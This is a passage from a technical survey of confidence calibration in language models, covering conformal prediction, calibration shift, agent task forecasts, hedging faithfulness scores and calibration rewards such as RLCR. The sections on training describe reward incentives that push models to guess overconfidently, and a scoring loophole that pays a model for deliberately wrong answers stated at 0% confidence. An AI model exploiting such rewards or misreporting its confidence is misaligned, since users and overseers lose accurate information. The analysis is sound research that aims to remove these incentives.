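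Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a chosen set of groups. The software finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how many answers it affects, and replaces those answers' scores with their observed success rate. It repeats this until the remaining errors are small. The researchers first grouped answers by topic, then added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether the model corrected itself. Adding these groups reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5–15.0% on four datasets.

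### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes an error rate chosen in advance and finds a cut-off that meets it. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a system could show "B or C" instead of one answer with a percentage, and include the right option at least 90% of the time. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose the permitted error rate α, such as 0.1.
2. For each of n calibration questions, calculate 1 minus the score that the system gave to the right option.
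3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, show every option for which 1 minus the score is no greater than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th number. If the new question is like the others, its own number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90. In general, if there are no ties,

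$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{right option is shown})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This guarantee holds however poor the model's scores are, but a poor model produces longer lists and may have to show all four options. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a system could meet the 90% target by including the right option in 99% of easy cases and a much smaller share of hard ones.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from one pool of questions meet this condition, but a new question on a subject missing from the pool may not.

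In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to filter retrieved passages, setting the cut-off so that a correct passage should have a 90% chance of being kept. This is different from a 90% chance that a kept passage is correct, although the paper's formula describes the latter. If a search returns 10 correct and 90 incorrect passages, a filter could keep 9 of the correct ones and 45 of the incorrect ones. It would meet the 90% target, but only one in six kept passages would be correct.

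The filter was tested on 13 datasets, using BM25, a word-matching retriever, to return ten passages per question. If the assumptions held, about 90% of questions should have had at least one passage that passed. The table shows the actual share for six datasets, and the share of Llama 3 8B's answers, with and without the filter, that a GPT-3.5 judge rated as consistent.

| Dataset | Questions with a passage kept | Consistent answers, unfiltered | Consistent answers, filtered |
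|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD (contracts) | 94.8% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| ExpertQA (expert questions) | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| eManual (product manuals) | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

On the financial questions, the retriever often failed to find the correct passage. The calibration used only correct passages that the retriever had found, so it didn't represent questions for which it found none. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the guarantee does not hold generally, because it depends on the retriever and the documents. Where the retriever performed poorly, the filter also removed passages that would have helped the model. The generating model is old, but the statistical assumption would still fail with a newer one. The researchers suggest checking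 the share of questions for which the filter keeps a passage, which is easy to calculate, before relying on the filter.

### When the subject, users or model changes

Fedorova and colleagues measured what happens to a calibration when the subject changes. They fitted binning to Qwen3-8B's P(True) scores on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. Qwen3-8B was right on 83% of MMLU questions, 75% of MMLU-Pro, 62% of TriviaQA and 21% of PopQA. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

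| Fitted on | Used on | No calibration | Transferred | Refitted on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.148 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.137 |

Calibration transferred between the two similar exams was almost as good as a new one. Transferring it between MMLU and PopQA was worse than not calibrating at all, probably because it carried over the success rate of a much easier or harder dataset. Groups based on the reasoning transferred better than binning, with a score of 0.245 when fitted on MMLU and used on PopQA.

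Yeh and colleagues got better results with Platt scaling. When they fitted it on any one of their three datasets and applied it to another, it still reduced calibration error on average. They found that this transfer worked when a model's confidence was wrong in the same direction on both datasets, such as too high on both.

The relation between signals can change too. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a variant of its method that was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics questions. The study suggests that token probability and agreement were related differently in each set. Weights in a combined score may therefore need refitting even if each signal still works on its own.

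A calibration can become wrong when the users change, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the 200 answers above 0.9 came from 100 general questions, 90 of them answered correctly, and 100 specialist questions, 50 of them answered correctly. If specialist questions later make up 80% of the questions in this range, the expected success rate falls from 70% to 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). Developers can correct for this without collecting new answers by giving specialist questions more weight. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this correction requires the success rate for each kind of question to stay the same and the old sample to include every kind that new users ask.

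For changes that break these conditions, a small new sample can be enough. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Li and Yang recovered most of the calibration quality with about 50 labelled examples from the new setting. Their method relies on the score still ranking answers well, which it may not do. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that when biomedical questions became much harder, AUROC fell to about 0.5, so no rescaling could have made the signal useful.

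A confidence estimator can also perform worse on a new version of the model. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, trained estimators on early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of open models and tested them on later ones. On trivia questions answered by Olmo 3 32B, the old estimators had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.898 for estimators trained on the later checkpoints. The gap was much larger on questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong, at 0.688 against 0.827, so an estimator's overall score can be high even when it performs much worse on questions where the model's knowledge has changed.

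Some calibrators still work after smaller changes. The one in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) kept an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119 when moved between training stages of one model, but was less consistent after larger changes. Developers can't rely on AI companies' documentation to find out whether a calibrator will still work after a change. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major frontier models and found no calibration curves in any published after GPT-4's.

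After changing the model version, prompt, retriever or sampling temperature, developers should rerun the held-out questions, since the scores themselves may have changed. If the subject or users change, they also need new questions that represent the current use. In both cases, it makes sense to check AUROC before refitting. If AUROC has fallen, the system needs a better signal. Otherwise, a new map from scores to percentages and new conformal cut-offs may be enough.

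### Answers, claims and whole tasks

A displayed percentage should also specify whether it applies to a single claim or to the whole answer. If an answer contains ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is free of errors is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Labeling the whole answer "95%" would therefore greatly overstate its reliability. Someone checking one date in a biography needs the confidence for that claim, while someone who plans to publish the text unedited needs the confidence for the whole answer. Calibrating both kinds of label requires separate records of graded claims and graded answers.

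For an AI agent, it is often most useful to display confidence in the whole task, such as booking a trip, which may take dozens of steps. Multiplying the confidence levels of the steps doesn't generally give the right level for the task, because one step's outcome can depend on another's. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, each step still has a 50% chance of success, but the task always fails.

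For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$P(\text{both})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the right overall probability only if ρ, the correlation between steps, is zero. Real steps are often correlated, because an agent builds on its earlier work. Lin and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3.5-9B over 512 attempts in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the measured success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of getting them all right, but the agent did so 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

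Correlation made these products too low. Overconfidence in the steps makes them too high, and this effect can be much larger. In a second experiment, the researchers joined four independent questions into one task and multiplied the model's stated confidence in each answer. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole task. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as correlation.

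Multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, although agents can undo mistakes. In ALFWorld attempts where Qwen made an error, it got back to where it had been before the first error about 60% of the time, but it completed the task only 10% of the time, mostly because it had used up too many of its 50 steps. A perfect forecast of whether each step was correct would not have accounted for this.

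Another option is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions that required searching for several facts. The forecasts had a calibration error of 0.125 over all steps together, but they were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth and last. Isotonic regression fitted to all steps together reduced the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro's late forecasts on the same questions were also too high, as were those of two smaller models in ALFWorld.

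Calibration therefore needs checking separately for early and late steps, against the outcome of the whole task. It also helps to compare the agent's forecast with one based only on the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the agent's forecast had 0.533. For Llama 3.1 8B, the agent's forecast had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher in attempts that failed. Recalibration turned those forecasts into almost the same number every time. Their calibration error fell below 0.001, but they no longer indicated which attempts would fail.

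Calibrating an agent's forecasts can take relatively few examples. On the search questions, 25 completed tasks with known outcomes were enough to improve calibration in about three quarters of repeated trials, and 200 were enough in nearly all of them. The extra examples did not make the forecasts better at ranking successful tasks above failed ones.

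## Matching the wording of an answer to its measured confidence

A calibrated percentage can conflict with the wording of the answer beside it, as when the label shows 60% but the sentence reads "It opened in 1986". Where a chatbot shows no label, the wording is the reader's only signal of confidence. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time in that test but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses.

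### Scoring how certain a sentence sounds

Yona and colleagues define a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to its being true, judging only by its wording and not by what they know about the subject. "It opened in 1986" has a decisiveness close to 1, and "It may have opened in 1986" has a lower one.

Asking people to rate every sentence would be slow, so researchers use a language model as the judge. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash split each answer into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1 for how confident it sounds, with a few scored examples in the prompt. To check the scores, they put hedges such as "I think" into 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with people's average ratings of those phrases. The correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the prompt from an earlier study. On 800 longer texts that people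 had rated directly, the correlation was 0.68.

Correlations of this size leave a lot of error in individual scores, but much of it cancels out in averages. Liu and Cohan had the same judge score 110 sentences for each of 16 hedging phrases. The judge's average for "likely" was 0.71, against a human median of 0.70. The largest difference was for "probably not", where the judge's average was 0.33 and the human median was 0.25. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. GPT-5's scores on the 800 longer texts had a correlation of only 0.55 with the human ratings.

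The judge's own knowledge may also affect its scores. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models assigned roughly the same numbers to probability words as people do, but the numbers shifted with each model's beliefs about the statement. A judge might therefore score a hedged claim as more decisive if it believes the claim is true.

### The faithfulness score

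The faithfulness of an answer is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence over its N claims:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Confidence here means the model's own certainty, and Liu, Yona and colleagues measured it by comparing each claim with 20 fresh answers. Suppose a model writes that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986 and that it is more likely than not on Hope Road. The model states the date without hedging, so the date has a decisiveness of 1.0, but its confidence is 0.5 because half of the fresh answers give another year. The address has a decisiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.6. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Subtracting that average from 1 gives a faithfulness score of 0.75.

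A plain average of these scores over many answers can be misleading. When a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence. If its confidence is 1 on 90 questions and 0.2 on 10 others, its average faithfulness is 0.92, even though its wording never changes with its confidence. Researchers therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten equal ranges of confidence, average the faithfulness within each range, and then average the ten results with equal weight. A model that never hedges averages about 0.05 in the lowest range, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is 0.5.

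This is why Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has no relation to its confidence. However, such a model can also score higher. If every claim has the same decisiveness d, and the model's confidence covers the whole scale evenly, then

$$\mathrm{cMFG}=1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

The result is 0.5 when d is 1 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that hedged every answer to the same moderate degree would score 0.75 without distinguishing what it knows from what it is guessing, so only a score above 0.75 rules out such uniform hedging.

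Fixed ranges also cause a problem when few of a model's answers fall in some of them. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, introduced a variant called cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. The variant is more stable, but it gives uniform wording an even higher score. If all of a model's confidence values lie between 0.6 and 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores about 0.9.

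Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models in the MetaFaith study had an average cMFG between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten sets of questions. Their answers often had a decisiveness near 1 even when the models were very uncertain. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones also score modestly. Using MetaFaith's prompt, which is meant to better match wording to confidence, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues measured an average cMFG\* of 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for GPT-5.

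### Asking the model to hedge or to reflect

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to express uncertainty where appropriate. Liu, Yona and colleagues tried four short instructions of this kind. With the best instruction for each set of questions, the 16 models' average cMFG rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording mattered little. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples or a promised reward, added at most 0.08 on average for any model, and none helped in every case.

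A method meant to improve factual accuracy can make the wording of answers match the model's own certainty less well. One such method has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it answers. It lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.21 on PopQA, the set of short factual questions.

MetaFaith uses a "master" prompt to have a strong model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) write instructions for the model that will answer the questions. In the most successful version, these instructions describe the answering model as highly sensitive to its own certainty and give examples of hedging phrases. The instructions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, so the method needs no training and works with closed models.

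The researchers generated 20 versions of these instructions, and all worked about equally well. They also tested a version with the hedging phrases but without the description of self-awareness. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA:

| Model | Plain instruction | Hedging phrases only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
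| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging phrases alone account for between half and three quarters of the gain. No score is above 0.75, so part of the improvement could come from more hedging overall instead of better-placed hedging. But human annotators preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the plain instruction 83% of the time.

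The prompt may reduce accuracy. Liu, Yona and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same, but in later tests by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues it fell from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 51% for Qwen3-8B.

### Rewriting the answer to fit a score

Prompting relies on the model to judge its own certainty and pick a suitable phrase. Yeh and colleagues separate these tasks. Their method, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration (RALC), measures confidence first and then has a second model edit the answer to fit:

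1. Estimate the confidence of the original answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 repeated answers.
2. Correct the estimate with Platt scaling, fitted on questions with known answers.
3. Search a list of hedging phrases for the five whose usual interpretation is closest to the corrected estimate.
4. Give the answer and the five phrases to a language model, which rewrites the answer.

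Suppose 14 of 20 answers agree, so the raw estimate is 0.70. Platt scaling with the earlier example values (w = 0.5 and b = −0.25) lowers it to 0.54. The search then returns phrases that readers would take to mean a slightly better than even chance.

To build the list, the researchers collected phrases from three commercial models and inserted each into a set of unverifiable statements. Three small language models, standing in for human readers, then rated how confident each statement sounded. Because readers may agree closely about one phrase and differ widely about another, the list stores the spread of these ratings as well as the average, and the search uses both.

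Yeh and colleagues tested RALC with five open models on three sets of questions. They again used the three small models to estimate how confident each answer sounded, and compared these estimates with whether the answers were right. Rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% when RALC used agreement among repeated answers, by 42–51% when it used token probabilities, and by 38–43% when it used the original wording. RALC also did better than a plain instruction to hedge. When they gave the editing model the corrected estimate without any phrases, it preserved the answers' meaning equally well, but its wording followed the estimate less closely.

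The same three small models rated the phrases and the finished answers, so the test may overstate how well the method works, though Yeh and colleagues did check the models' ratings against human annotations. They use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how little a reader would have to revise their impression after learning whether the answer was right. RALC therefore aims to match the wording to whether the answer is correct, which requires an answer key. A developer who wanted the wording to match the model's own certainty could skip the second step and use the agreement directly.

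Liu, Caciularu and colleagues rewrite answers so that the wording matches the model's confidence. They first train a model to give each sentence a score that matches the model's own certainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then turns the scores into hedges, following instructions about style and audience. This conversion changed the average cMFG\* little. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.84 for the numerical scores and 0.82 for the rewritten text, and for Qwen3-8B it was 0.83 for both.

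### Whether a model's hedges have a meaning of their own

A model could use "perhaps" differently from most people and still use it consistently. If "perhaps" always went with a confidence of about 0.8, a developer could translate it. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's measured confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase. These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B:

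| Phrase | SimpleQA (hard facts) | PopQA (facts) | HaluEval (spotting errors) | MMLU (exams) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Models use the same phrase at very different levels of confidence. Qwen was more confident in science answers it hedged with "possibly" than in SimpleQA answers it hedged with "probably". For many of the models, the confidence behind a phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a hedge partly reflected how an answer compared with others from the same dataset.

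A translation table works reasonably well within one dataset but less well on another. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On questions from another dataset, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more consistent signal than which hedge it contains.

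Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt adapted from MetaFaith on four of the models. The prompt made the average confidence behind different phrases more similar. The spread, measured relative to the average, fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the suspicion that some of MetaFaith's gain comes from more hedging rather than more precise hedging.

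### Hesitation in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" while working on a problem. Readers who can see this text may take them as signs of doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues tested whether such phrases indicate low confidence, using seven models and five sets of questions that ranged from easy to very hard.

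The researchers kept the question and the earlier steps fixed, generated ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original next step. Comparing whole repeated answers doesn't work well here, because two attempts at a problem may take different steps. The researchers also estimated confidence from token probabilities, and from token probabilities combined with hidden states, a method that includes doubt from earlier steps in its estimates for later ones.

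The three estimates differed for the same text. The decisiveness of a model's reasoning correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated continuations. Token probabilities also depend on wording, which may explain part of the closer match. Whether a model's reasoning appears faithful therefore depends heavily on how the researcher measures confidence.

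To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the averages on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from token probabilities | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
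| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Both models sounded much less decisive after training, but Llama's measured confidence rose slightly, and Qwen's fell by far less than its decisiveness. The models had probably learned hesitant phrases as a style, so these phrases are weak evidence of doubt. The judge may also exaggerate the mismatch, since "let me check" describes the model's next step and isn't a claim that can be true or false.

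Instructions to express uncertainty, including a MetaFaith prompt, left the average cMFG\* of reasoning models almost unchanged, though they improved accuracy. Wording that closely matched a model's confidence could still be a poor guide to whether its answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and confidence estimates between 0.65 and 0.73, but got only 6% of the answers right.

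### What readers understand by "likely"

A decisiveness score of 0.7 describes how a typical reader interprets the wording, but individual readers can differ a lot. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Other phrases, such as "likely", are less ambiguous, though the spread varies between studies. In the survey that Liu and Cohan used to check their judge, the median for "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 65% and 75%. An older study, which *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) includes in its pooled estimates, found a middle range of 55% to 85%.

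Small changes in wording also affect how much confidence an answer expresses. The pooled averages in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* are 59% for "somewhat likely", 72% for "quite likely" and 85% for "very likely". An editing model that swaps one of these phrases for another to avoid repetition would change the expressed confidence by at least 13 percentage points.

How likely people think a phrase makes an event sound also depends on the event. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people assign the same phrase a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. People also gave "possible" a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. This may be partly because speakers often hedge to soften bad news, and listeners allow for this. So a medical chatbot that always used "possible" for a measured confidence of 40% could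 still lead patients to infer different probabilities for different illnesses.

### A fixed vocabulary or a number

One solution is to use a short list of phrases with fixed meanings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* names five that people interpret similarly enough to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence analysis: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Because people still interpret "possible" in a range of ways, even this list needs a visible key that gives the percentage for each phrase.

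A fixed set of phrases rounds the measured confidence, but the rounding error is often smaller than the error in the measurement. If five phrases each cover 20 percentage points, the middle of a phrase's range is at most 10 points from the measured value, while an agreement of 70% among ten repeated answers has a standard error of about 14 points. A short list is also easier to check, because a developer can collect all the answers that contain "likely" and count how many were right. Dozens of phrases would require dozens of such counts.

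Stating confidence as a number avoids disagreement over what a word means. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers tended to prefer using words, while listeners preferred numbers. But a figure such as 52% implies a precision that few confidence signals have, although people treat multiples of five as approximations. Readers who are less comfortable with numbers may also misinterpret percentages.

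A developer can combine words and numbers by writing "likely (about 70%)". The reader can then see what "likely" means here, and can tell from "about" and the round figure that it is an estimate. A long answer with dozens of claims would be hard to read with a number after each one, so a fixed set of phrases with a key may be more practical.

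## Training models to report their own uncertainty

Training can change how a model reports its uncertainty, while recalibrating its scores or rewriting its sentences leaves the model itself unchanged. But the usual way of grading answers trains the model to guess when it is unsure.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. A random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and earns about 0.003 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

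"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, software gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers often reward only right answers. Under that rule, a model will earn more reward by always guessing than by answering "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

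Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, alone produces false statements. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument about grading explains why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know".

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for an error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has a chance p of being right, attempting it pays when

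$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p>t.$$

For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, the expected score is zero. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

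Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same, since developers can ignore a separate test for false statements. They also want each question's instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers, because the model otherwise has no information about how cautious to be.

A stated threshold helps only if the model can judge whether an answer meets it. Ghosh and colleagues' small Qwen models often declined to answer questions for which they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

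### How human preferences affect confidence

Chatbot developers also train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this bias.

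In the usual reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. Suppose people choose "It opened in 1986" over "It may have opened in 1986" 60% of the time. The unhedged version then gets about 0.41 more reward, or ln(0.6/0.4), whether or not 1986 is correct.

The best-known evidence dates from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice options were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Another study that year found that preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so the training did not harm both equally.

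Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, isolated the effect of rewarding only correct answers by training Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The share of correct answers rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. After training, its AUROC was 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score both equalled the share of wrong answers. A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would get exactly these scores, so the lower ECE does not show better calibration.

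The ECE fell because the model made fewer mistakes, a side effect that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also warns about. On six unfamiliar question sets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

These results concern rewards for correctness, so they don't show the effect of human preferences. Current commercial models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test, still express high confidence, but tests of finished products can't show which stage of training caused it.

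### Rewards for accurate confidence

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues build the Brier score, which is proper, into the reward. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

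$$R=y-(c-y)^2.$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R]=p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=2pc-c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60%, but only 0.20 when it states 100%. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

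Without the first term of the reward, y, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence. Even with that term, some proper rules fail. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero. The logarithmic score puts no upper limit on penalties, and Damani and colleagues prove that suitably scaled rules that do limit them avoid this problem.

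*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a version that weights correctness by α and calibration by 1 − α. Reporting accurate confidence is optimal for any α below 1, but a small α brings back the incentive to be wrong on purpose. With α = 0.2, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0.8, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given at 50% confidence, scores 0.7 on average.

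RLCR is closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. Multiplying their scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for declining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds up these scores over every threshold from 0 to 1, assuming that the system answers whenever its stated confidence c reaches the threshold:

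$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt=cy-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

Because y² = y, the RLCR reward simplifies to 2cy − c², which is twice this total. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to grading the model with penalties at all thresholds at once.

### What RLCR changes

In RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that some would be hard or impossible to answer from the text. They also tested the model on unfamiliar questions about trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

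| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Correct, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. RLCR did slightly better without needing a second model.

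RLCR improved discrimination, but most of the gain in the Brier score came from lowering the average confidence. On HotpotQA, the Brier score was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with RLCR. Stating 62% for every answer, as System A would, gives a score of about 0.235, so more than four fifths of the improvement required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned something about individual answers, and this improvement persisted on unfamiliar questions. Calibration carried over less well, and the ECE on those questions was still large, at 0.21.

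The results were weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics. RLCR had the same ECE as the classifier on mathematics (0.10) but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, with an AUROC of 0.60.

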